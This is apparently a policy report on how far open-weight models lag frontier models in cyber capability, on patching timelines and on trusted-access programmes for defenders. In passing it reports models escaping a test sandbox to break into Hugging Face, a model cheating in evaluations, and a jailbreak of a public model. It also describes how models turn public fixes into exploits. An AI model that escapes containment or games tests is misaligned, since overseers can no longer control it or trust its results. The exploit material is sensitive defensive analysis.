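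Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarises the result as near parity. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, because it competes with Z.ai and has defended its own decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But other evaluations also suggest that open-weight models are gaining cyber capability. CAISI's September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues quote, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

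Z.ai achieved this in about two months without training a new base model. It reused GLM-5.2's base model, and *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain to post-training, the later stages in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. This makes the lag harder to forecast. A government that watches for large new training runs could miss such a jump.

Performance was weaker on less artificial tasks. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had GLM-5.3 build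 working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is the longest of the recent ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October, above GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and just below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. Barry therefore put the lag at six to seven months.

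Epoch counted back from October, though, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for some weeks. Counting back from the end of August, when its weights were due to be published, shortens the lag by nearly two months, to roughly four to five months, and removes most of the apparent disagreement with AISI.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model | What the testers measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
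| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | A long simulated attack | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Several cyber benchmarks | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Cyber index | 6–7 months, counted to October | Mantell and Stewart |
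| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Three simulated networks | About 4.5 months | Faisal |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | General ability | 64 days | Raschka |

The measured lag also depends heavily on the task. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about vulnerabilities, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). By that test, it caught up with a June model in less than three months. On ExploitBench, the same two models are more than 23 points apart. In Z.ai's timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, so the extra time helped Mythos 5 more. Open-weight models seem to catch up sooner at understanding flaws than at the long work of exploiting them.

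An open-weight model's lag in general ability is a poor guide to its lag in cyber ability, which can be smaller or larger. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on cyber than overall. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but it achieved full control on none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so on 20 on average. An American official has accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. The accusation is unproven, but The Decoder suggests it could explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results, since the model would have learned much less about hacking if Moonshot mostly collected answers about programming and general knowledge.

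Four months is a sensible lag to assume in cybersecurity planning. AISI and CAISI both estimated a four-month lag for GLM-5.2, and the estimates for the later models are only slightly longer. Planning for seven months would be a serious mistake if the lag turned out to be four.

### Where the measurements can go wrong

A model's test results depend partly on elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance by writing better instructions, giving it better tools or letting it run for longer. AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models in July and thinks it therefore slightly underestimated them. An attacker who spends weeks tuning one model might get better performance from it, in which case the true lag is shorter than measured.

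Token limits may instead make the lag look too short. AISI found that recent models benefit most from larger token budgets, so a low limit can understate the frontier models' advantage. To check for this, AISI repeated the comparison in July with 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 tasks, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

Agent software also affects scores. CAISI notes that its scores on a well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. A comparison is therefore much more reliable when one tester runs both models than when one score comes from a developer's announcement and the other from a government report. The ExploitBench comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview has this weakness.

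Developers also have an incentive to train for the tests that customers look at. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested it on PortBench, a private benchmark that Z.ai couldn't have trained on, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Models may also cheat during the test. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular caught the model cheating in evaluations separate from its simulated attacks. A tester who checks only the final answer would credit the model for work it didn't do. Testers can reduce both problems by using private tasks and reviewing the record of each run.

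A test can't separate models that all score near its maximum. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 had this problem and hid a large difference in exploit development. AISI's narrow tasks are now almost too easy as well, since Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time. Once open-weight models do the same, these tasks will show no lag behind newer models, however large the real gap is. AISI's harder ranges in December avoided this problem, and Zero Energy still separates Kimi K3.1 Pro from the newest OpenAI models.

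None of AISI's ranges had active defenders watching the network or responding to alarms, and the two Doing Life networks were deliberately built with a route for the attacker. This probably has little effect on the estimated lag, because open and closed models faced the same conditions. It matters much more for claims about what a model can do in absolute terms. Kimi K3.1 Pro can attack a small network with ordinary protection and nobody on duty, but these tests don't show that it can break into a well-defended company.

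Measuring from the closed model's release date causes a different kind of error, because developers have models before they announce them. Raschka warns that laboratories may have privately reached the scores on his chart earlier, and according to AISI, Mythos 5 wasn't Anthropic's most capable model. A single name can also cover several versions. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested couldn't complete a range called "Cooling Tower", but a later version did so in three of ten attempts. If a developer had a capability two months before release, the technical lag is two months longer than the published one. Defenders benefit from those two months only if the developer shares the model with them or at least warns them.

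### Biology

There is much less evidence for a lag in dangerous biology capabilities. AISI's July study covers only cyber capabilities, and AISI says nobody should use it to draw conclusions about others.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. But CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave bad advice could get the same result. The test measures safeguards, so it can't show how many months GLM-5.2 is behind.

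GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 90.9 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 92.9 for Mythos Preview. These scores are effectively the same, given a margin of error of about two points either way. On the harder olympiad problems in FrontierScience, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent and the three American models scored between 79 and 83. An open-weight model can therefore be nearly level with the frontier in textbook science. However, neither test covers laboratory work or pathogens, and scores on GPQA Diamond are close to the test's ceiling.

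A proper measurement would follow the same four steps as in cyber. Researchers could repeat AISI's experiment in which non-experts wrote a protocol for viral recovery, giving some participants an open-weight model and others a series of older closed models. They would then find the earliest closed model that helped as much as the open-weight one. This would need human participants and expert graders, so it would be slower and more expensive than running a benchmark. Without such a result, a biosecurity planner shouldn't use the cyber figure. The near-parity in textbook science is a reason to allow for a shorter lag.

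## Estimating how long defenders need

A four-month lag gives defenders plenty of time to update a web browser but far too little to update every router or hospital scanner. AI has shortened the early stages of fixing a flaw much more than the late ones.

### From discovery to installation

Someone first has to find the flaw. The next step is triage, which means checking that the flaw is real and deciding how serious it is. Programmers then write, test and release a fix, and users install it.

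AI has sped up bug discovery most. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the company fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Two of the bugs it describes were 15 and 20 years old. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that two successive versions of Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

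Google's staff used to spend 5 to 30 minutes triaging each bug report, sometimes longer. An automated system now discards spam and duplicates, reproduces the flaw, estimates its severity and assigns it to an engineer. Google estimates that this saves hundreds of hours a month. It needed to save time because by March 2026 it had already received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025.

Triage is harder for people who receive reports from someone else's model. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings in Anthropic's public record of the flaws its models had found. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. People have to resolve these disagreements, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its pace. Some maintainers have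 asked the company to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer. Anthropic published the figure in May, when maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average presumably didn't include the slowest repairs yet.

AI can speed up repair too. At Google, one AI agent drafts several fixes, another picks the best, and others write tests. This can save a developer weeks. But people still review the results, and Mozilla needed more than 100 contributors to get through its backlog. Companies that repair their own code have an easier time than volunteer maintainers, who have to coordinate with outsiders. Anthropic's business customers used its Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

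Release schedules have also become shorter, mostly because companies changed their policies. Chrome moved from a major version every four weeks to one every two weeks on 8 September, a change announced in *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026). It also gets weekly security updates, and Google is testing two a week. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Microsoft still releases most Windows patches once a month.

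Google says triage, repair, testing and release together take one or two days. This presumably applies to urgent fixes, since the same article says fixes typically take weeks to reach most users by the normal route.

### Browsers, servers and devices

Installation is the slowest stage for many systems, and AI has done little to shorten it so far. Browsers are the easiest case because they download updates themselves and the user only has to restart them, though people put this off. Google is working on a way to replace parts of Chrome while it runs, and on Macs Chrome now restarts itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open.

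A company can't treat its servers this way. Its staff often have to test a patch first in case it crashes something, and many patches require downtime, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains. Even Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages companies' updates and is probably faster than most, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of a company's machines. It forces a restart on day 11.

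Most companies are much slower. Verizon's 2026 report on security breaches gives a median of 43 days to patch a flaw, up from 32 the year before. Companies patched only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The median presumably leaves out flaws that companies never patched. CPO Magazine points out that the data end in October 2025, so the models of 2026 can't explain the slowdown. A likelier cause is that companies had 50 percent more critical flaws to deal with.

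Equipment at the edge of a company's network, such as the gateways that let staff connect from home, is particularly exposed because anyone on the internet can reach it. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report found that companies had fully patched only about 54 percent of the exploited flaws in such equipment, according to SecurityWeek.

Some devices are difficult or impossible to update. Factory controllers and medical devices may run on fixed maintenance schedules, or use software that only the manufacturer can change. Others no longer have manufacturer support. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, mentions attacks in autumn 2026 on supermarket refrigeration controllers that no longer get updates. Finding more flaws in such a device doesn't help its owner much, because the owner has to replace it or disconnect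 it from the internet. How long that takes depends mostly on money.

### How a published fix helps attackers

The patch gap is the time between a security fix becoming public and reaching users. During this time, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was. This used to take specialists weeks. The worldwide WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw it used.

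Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much faster Anthropic's models could turn a security fix into an exploit. They chose 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. For each fix, the model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the software from before and after the fix. To succeed, it had to write an exploit that read a secret file on the unpatched copy but failed on the patched one.

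Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits in about 12 hours, and the first took just under an hour. Fixes were public for a median of 19 days before their release. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, wrote two exploits with its safeguards switched off.

This was easier than attacking a real user because the researchers told the models which changes fixed security flaws. The models also attacked only the JavaScript software, without the browser's other protections in place.

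The researchers also tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches to the core of Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the model had to work from the compiled program, which is very hard for people to read. It still built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at about $2,000 each. Keeping source code secret therefore makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them.

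In October, Epoch AI researchers set a harder test for an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. They had it attack the complete Firefox browser using only information that was public when each version came out (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Mozilla publishes the code for its fixes before shipping them and describes them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). GLM-5.3 therefore had to work out which changes concerned security.

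Its task was to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt had a limit of 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. The computation cost about $1,000 per version, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal would have to repeat some of that preparation, so the first exploit would cost more than $1,000, but later ones would be cheap.

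The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. GLM-5.3 found it without help in every attempt, so it was not relying only on patches to find flaws. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

The researchers spent about as much on Chrome without success. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They also decline to say how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence. That caution seems right, since the experiment didn't measure how many flaws GLM-5.3 could have helped Mozilla find and fix.

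Ament and colleagues advise software projects to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions to the public release faster. They also advise against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. KIberblick reports that the researchers worry most about routers and phone operating systems, whose updates often take weeks or months.

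A simple calculation shows what faster releases could achieve. Suppose a project ships an update every T days, fixes become public at random times between updates, and all users install each update immediately. If an attacker needs e days to build an exploit, and e is less than T, users are exposed to it for an average of

(T − e)²/(2T) days

With weekly updates and an exploit that takes two days to develop, the average exposure is 1.8 days. Updating every three and a half days reduces it to 0.3 days, a drop of more than 80 percent, because many fixes arrive before the attacker has finished. If the exploit takes only 12 hours, the same change cuts exposure from 3.0 days to 1.3. Real users are exposed for longer because they don't all restart their browsers right away.

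Fixes may also be hard to keep private. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, starting from little more than a rough idea of what the flaw involved. Open-source projects often discuss a flaw within a small group before they announce it, and one careless remark could now be enough for outsiders to find it.

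Faster patching can't help against attackers who strike before a patch exists. Ezra and Zhang cite figures from the security firm Mandiant on the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack, which fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. By 2025, the first attack came an average of seven days before disclosure. These figures presumably cover only flaws that attackers used. Professional attackers had got ahead of patches before AI agents could do this work, so AI didn't start the trend, though it may let less skilled people do the same.

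### What it costs to look for flaws

A defender has to examine a whole system, while an attacker may need to find only one flaw. Suppose a program has 1,000 components, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and an AI model can reliably examine a component for $1,000. The defender would pay $1 million to check them all. An attacker who examines components in random order would find the first flaw after about 91 components on average, which would cost about $91,000.

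*Tipping the Scales* warns that this asymmetry could get worse if defenders can't afford to run the strongest models everywhere. Most earlier security tools needed little computation, so the problem is fairly new. The paper also predicts that unreliable AI will hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker may not care if a tool sometimes crashes the target, but a hospital can't use defensive software that sometimes crashes its systems.

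But the attacker's search becomes more expensive as defenders fix flaws. If the defender in the example fixes nine of the ten, the attacker has to examine about 500 components on average, which costs about $500,000. If the defender fixes all ten, the attacker can spend the full $1 million and find nothing.

Defenders have other advantages. The makers of closed-source software can give their models the source code, while attackers have to work from the compiled program. Any developer can also test code before releasing it. Google scans changes to Chrome every day and says it stopped more than 20 flaws in May before they reached users. Once a company has searched its old code thoroughly, it mainly has to pay to check new code.

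A well-designed program also forces an attacker to find more than one flaw. Mozilla says a single serious bug usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection. When Mozilla's own models looked for a way through these layers, they repeatedly tried a method that an earlier design change had already blocked.

Mozilla's Bobby Holley expects easier bug discovery to favour defenders. He argues that attackers used to benefit from bugs that only people could find, because they could spend months of work on a single one (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*). Schneier agrees, provided that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026).

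Browser makers largely meet that condition, and they have large budgets. A volunteer who maintains a small library may have neither the money to scan it nor the time to deal with the results. A company that takes six weeks to install a patch could even be less safe for a while if vulnerabilities become cheaper to find, because each published fix gives attackers a clue about a flaw the company hasn't patched yet.

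### Biology

In biology, screening is probably the closest thing to a software patch. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. The software for this already exists, but adoption has been slow. The US government first published guidance on screening in 2010, and in 2024 no federal law required suppliers to follow it.

Health authorities need sampling sites, laboratories and staff to detect a pathogen, whether they test sewage or hospital patients. Finding an engineered pathogen is harder than tracking a familiar one, because a test for known viruses may miss it. Building a detection network is likely to take years.

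The COVID-19 vaccines show how fast vaccine development can go. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and almost 11 months later, in early December, Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete a large trial. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the genome. Trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining time, so an AI model that only designs vaccines faster wouldn't save much time. Vaccinating roughly half the world's population then took about another year.

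Protective equipment is quicker to obtain, and a good respirator works against many airborne pathogens, including unknown ones. So governments can buy it before they know which pathogen they will face, but they also have to maintain their stocks. The US gave out much of its national stockpile of respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

### Comparing these times with the lag

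Suppose defenders get a new model four to seven months before an open-weight model matches it, which is the lag AISI measured for cyber capabilities. To have a fix installed before the open-weight model catches up, defenders must find the flaw early enough to leave time for all the later stages.

The table allows two weeks for triage, repair and testing in every case. For a browser, it adds a week until the next release and an assumed week for users to restart it. For a company server, it adds a month until the next release and Verizon's figure of 43 days for installation. For a device, it adds an assumed six months for the manufacturer to release an update and the owner to install it.

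| System | Days from discovery to installation | Last day to find a flaw, four-month lag | Last day to find a flaw, seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 28 | Day 94 | Day 185 |
| Company server | 87 | Day 35 | Day 126 |
| Device with slow updates | 197 | Already too late on day 0 | Day 16 |

The actual interval in 2026 was between these two. GLM-5.3 came a little under five months after Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues describe its release as the arrival of the models that Project Glasswing was meant to prepare for. By the same reckoning, defenders had until about the start of August to find a flaw in a browser, but only until early June to find one in a company server.

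These dates are optimistic for servers. Half of the companies that install a patch take more than 43 days, which corresponds to a time constant τ of about two months in the earlier exposure formula. Many other companies never install it. The table also assumes that programmers can start on each flaw immediately. If a team can repair ten flaws a month and receives 60 reports at once, it needs six months to repair them all. With release and installation added, the last fix would take longer than even a seven-month lag.

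A head start also helps only with flaws that defenders find before it ends. Once an open-weight model can turn patches into exploits within two days, each new patch puts users at risk until they install it. A company that takes 43 days to install patches will face that risk every time, however well it used the four- or seven-month head start.

For biology, a lag of four to seven months would be too short to build a monitoring network and probably too short to pass a screening law. It wouldn't be enough for a vaccine either, because developers can't start work on one until someone has identified the new virus, which may be long after the model becomes available. A government could order respirators in that time, if manufacturers had the capacity to make them.

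## Giving defenders access first

A developer can give defenders a head start through trusted access, which means offering vetted users models or answers that the general public doesn't get. Anthropic and OpenAI started 2026 with very different ideas about who should have this access, but by the autumn their programmes looked much alike.

### What a programme has to decide

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, suggest two ways to choose which defenders get access first. One is by reach, since a cloud provider or a firm that runs security for many customers can protect all of them at once. The other is by consequence, which favours power grids and water plants because an attack on them would do the most harm. Anthropic seems to have used both when it enlarged Project Glasswing in June. It estimates that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million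 people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

OpenAI then checks applicants' identity and requires legal attestations about their work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), individual members also need a hardware security key from 1 September. This small device protects an account even if someone tricks its owner into typing the password on a fake page. It is much harder to check that a member has permission to test a particular system, because a professional testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it may type the same requests.

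The developer also has to decide what the model will do for each group. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from May, when a user asked for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user asked it to run the exploit against a live website, that version also refused. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, went ahead.

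Removing the filters around a model may not be enough to give defenders the help they need, because the model itself is also trained to refuse. OpenAI tested this with requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or building a complete exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5 percent of them with the filters on and 2.0 percent with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95 percent. Someone whose job is breaking into systems therefore gains almost nothing from a tier that only removes filters. The test is weak evidence about ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code, which models refuse less often.

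Logs help the developer catch a member who misuses the model, or an intruder who has taken over a member's account. But they may also contain details of unfixed flaws, so members have good reason to worry about logging. Anthropic's verification programme requires members to let the company retain their data. Customers whose data is not normally stored can set up a separate workspace for this, as Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains.

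In the autumn, OpenAI told members that it would use data from some of their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some members feared that OpenAI would use their work to train a competitor to their own businesses. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI then said members could still opt out of training, and that it would use the data only to prevent misuse. A programme should settle how it will use members' data before it opens, because a member who doesn't trust the developer can switch to an open-weight model and share no data with the developer.

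The last decision is when to widen access. OpenAI said in May that it expected to broaden access as its identity checks and monitoring improved. Anthropic said in June that a general release would have to wait for stronger safeguards. Neither condition depends on how soon an open-weight model will catch up, although defenders lose their head start when one does.

### Three designs

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, giving access to Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The public had no access. A closed list like this is quick to set up and fairly easy to police, but membership depends on whom the developer thinks of. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the first members were mostly large American firms. In June Anthropic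 added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

OpenAI chose verified tiers, in which anyone can apply and people who pass more checks get a more permissive model. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In August it split its wider cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work, without the outer filters, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for offensive testing.

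OpenAI announced its newest Red model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as OpenAI's July model had managed. OpenAI says the software's owners have patched all the flaws. OpenAI also began with a short list of Red customers, with the rest due to get the model over the next few weeks.

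Vetting users doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as intended. During the summer, OpenAI models under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face. A well-meaning customer could have the same problem while testing its own network. Johnson reports that OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the systems a user specifies and added monitoring for models that break rules.

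On 9 June, Anthropic tried a third design, selling one model in two forms. The public form, Claude Fable 5, passes requests about dangerous subjects, along with some harmless ones, to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A small number of vetted users got Claude Mythos 5, which doesn't have those restrictions. This design gives the public most of the benefit of a new model right away. However, Fable 5 has all the capabilities of Mythos 5, so a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) could give anyone access to them. A closed list avoids this risk because there is no public version to attack.

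| | Closed list | Verified tiers | One model in two forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Project Glasswing, April | Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| How defenders get in | The developer selects organisations | They apply and pass checks | The developer vets users of the restricted form |
| What the public gets | Older models only | The general model, with filters | The new model, with a fallback on dangerous subjects |
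| Main weakness | Leaves out most defenders | An impostor may pass the checks | A jailbreak exposes the restricted abilities |

The designs have since converged. On 6 October Anthropic opened a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and said it would move Glasswing's members into the tier called Specialized Access. Google now gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions through its Fairwind Program. A closed list makes sense for the first few weeks, when a few maintainers can protect many users. After that, tiers are better because they can grow without the developer picking every member.

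### What Glasswing achieved

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One member bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

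Anthropic hasn't published how many of those 10,000 flaws the partners fixed before comparable open weights appeared at the end of August. The value of the head start depends on this number. If the partners fixed 90 percent, about 1,000 serious flaws remained for attackers to find. If they fixed only 14 percent, the share of reported serious flaws that open-source maintainers had patched by May, about 8,600 remained. The partners probably did much better, since they can change their own code. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

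Public figures are available for open-source software, which Anthropic searches for vulnerabilities itself. Garrity checked the figures in early September, just after Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic's dashboard of reported vulnerabilities has later figures (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws, all severities | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
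| Reported to maintainers | About 2,500 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 421 | 629 |

So maintainers had patched about one in six of the reported flaws when the head start ended. The true number of fixes could be lower than 421, because Garrity found only 202 in Anthropic's detailed ledger, and the two sets of figures don't reconcile. It could also be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those fixes.

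Over the next two months, the number of reported flaws roughly doubled while the number of patches rose by half. Slow reporting also adds to the delay. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 through that route. That leaves up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws that may not have reached a maintainer, though some are duplicates or flaws the maintainer already knew about. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report them faster.

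More scanning would therefore do little good until more people are available to review and report the results. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help open-source maintainers, which it describes in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The fund provides Claude credits, which can help with drafting patches but can't cover volunteers' living expenses.

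Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic says publishing details too early would put users at risk. That is a good reason to keep an unpatched flaw secret, but it doesn't explain why the partners can't publish how many flaws they have fixed.

### The June order

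On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, restricting its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

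The government didn't publish the order. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak in Fable, which had been on sale for three days, and the White House responded with export controls. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing new models, as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports. Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both criticised the order. Export controls had never before covered the mere use of a model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

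Commerce had partly relented by 30 June, authorising release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown. In August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to a wider group of defenders.

The order came at a bad time for defenders abroad, ten days after Anthropic announced that it was admitting organisations from more than 15 countries. It is unclear how many of these organisations lost access to the older Mythos Preview. WireByte's *US Order Halts Global Access to Anthropic's AI Model* (2026) reports that some early testers kept it, but the two it names, Dragos and Cisco, are American. A foreign organisation that joined on 2 June had a 90-day head start, lasting until the end of August. If it lost the model for 18 of those days, it lost a fifth of that head start. Organisations outside the group of trusted partners may have waited longer.

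Foreign defenders could still use Anthropic's other models, and four days after the order they could also download GLM-5.2. But these models were all much weaker than Mythos 5 at building exploits.

A developer that plans to admit foreign defenders should now get the government's approval in advance, so that a later dispute about the public model doesn't cut off their access. OpenAI has continued to admit foreign defenders. In September it offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025.

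### The case against restricted access

Some critics object that restricted access leaves out the organisations that most need help. Hospitals, ports and utilities often have old systems and few security staff, and they have to compete with banks to hire more. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that security companies have little reason to build products for such small and varied customers.

However, a hospital with nobody to run Mythos wouldn't gain much from being allowed to use it. Ee and Kraprayoon accept this, but defend restricted access because it gives defenders time to prepare. They want governments to use that time to turn models into tools a hospital can use, test the tools on simulated copies of real systems, and send engineers to install them. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on automatic patching tools for hospitals. In *Daybreak for Frontline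 Defenders*, OpenAI promises $1 billion to help essential services with training, technical support and cheaper access. Part of that sum is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so the promise probably costs the company much less than $1 billion.

A second objection is that attackers already have open-weight models, so restrictions mostly hinder defenders. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA (the Center for European Policy Analysis), cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Safeguards on commercial frontier models blocked the company's attempt to investigate with them, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Saxe adds that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the developers employ people to watch for and block them.

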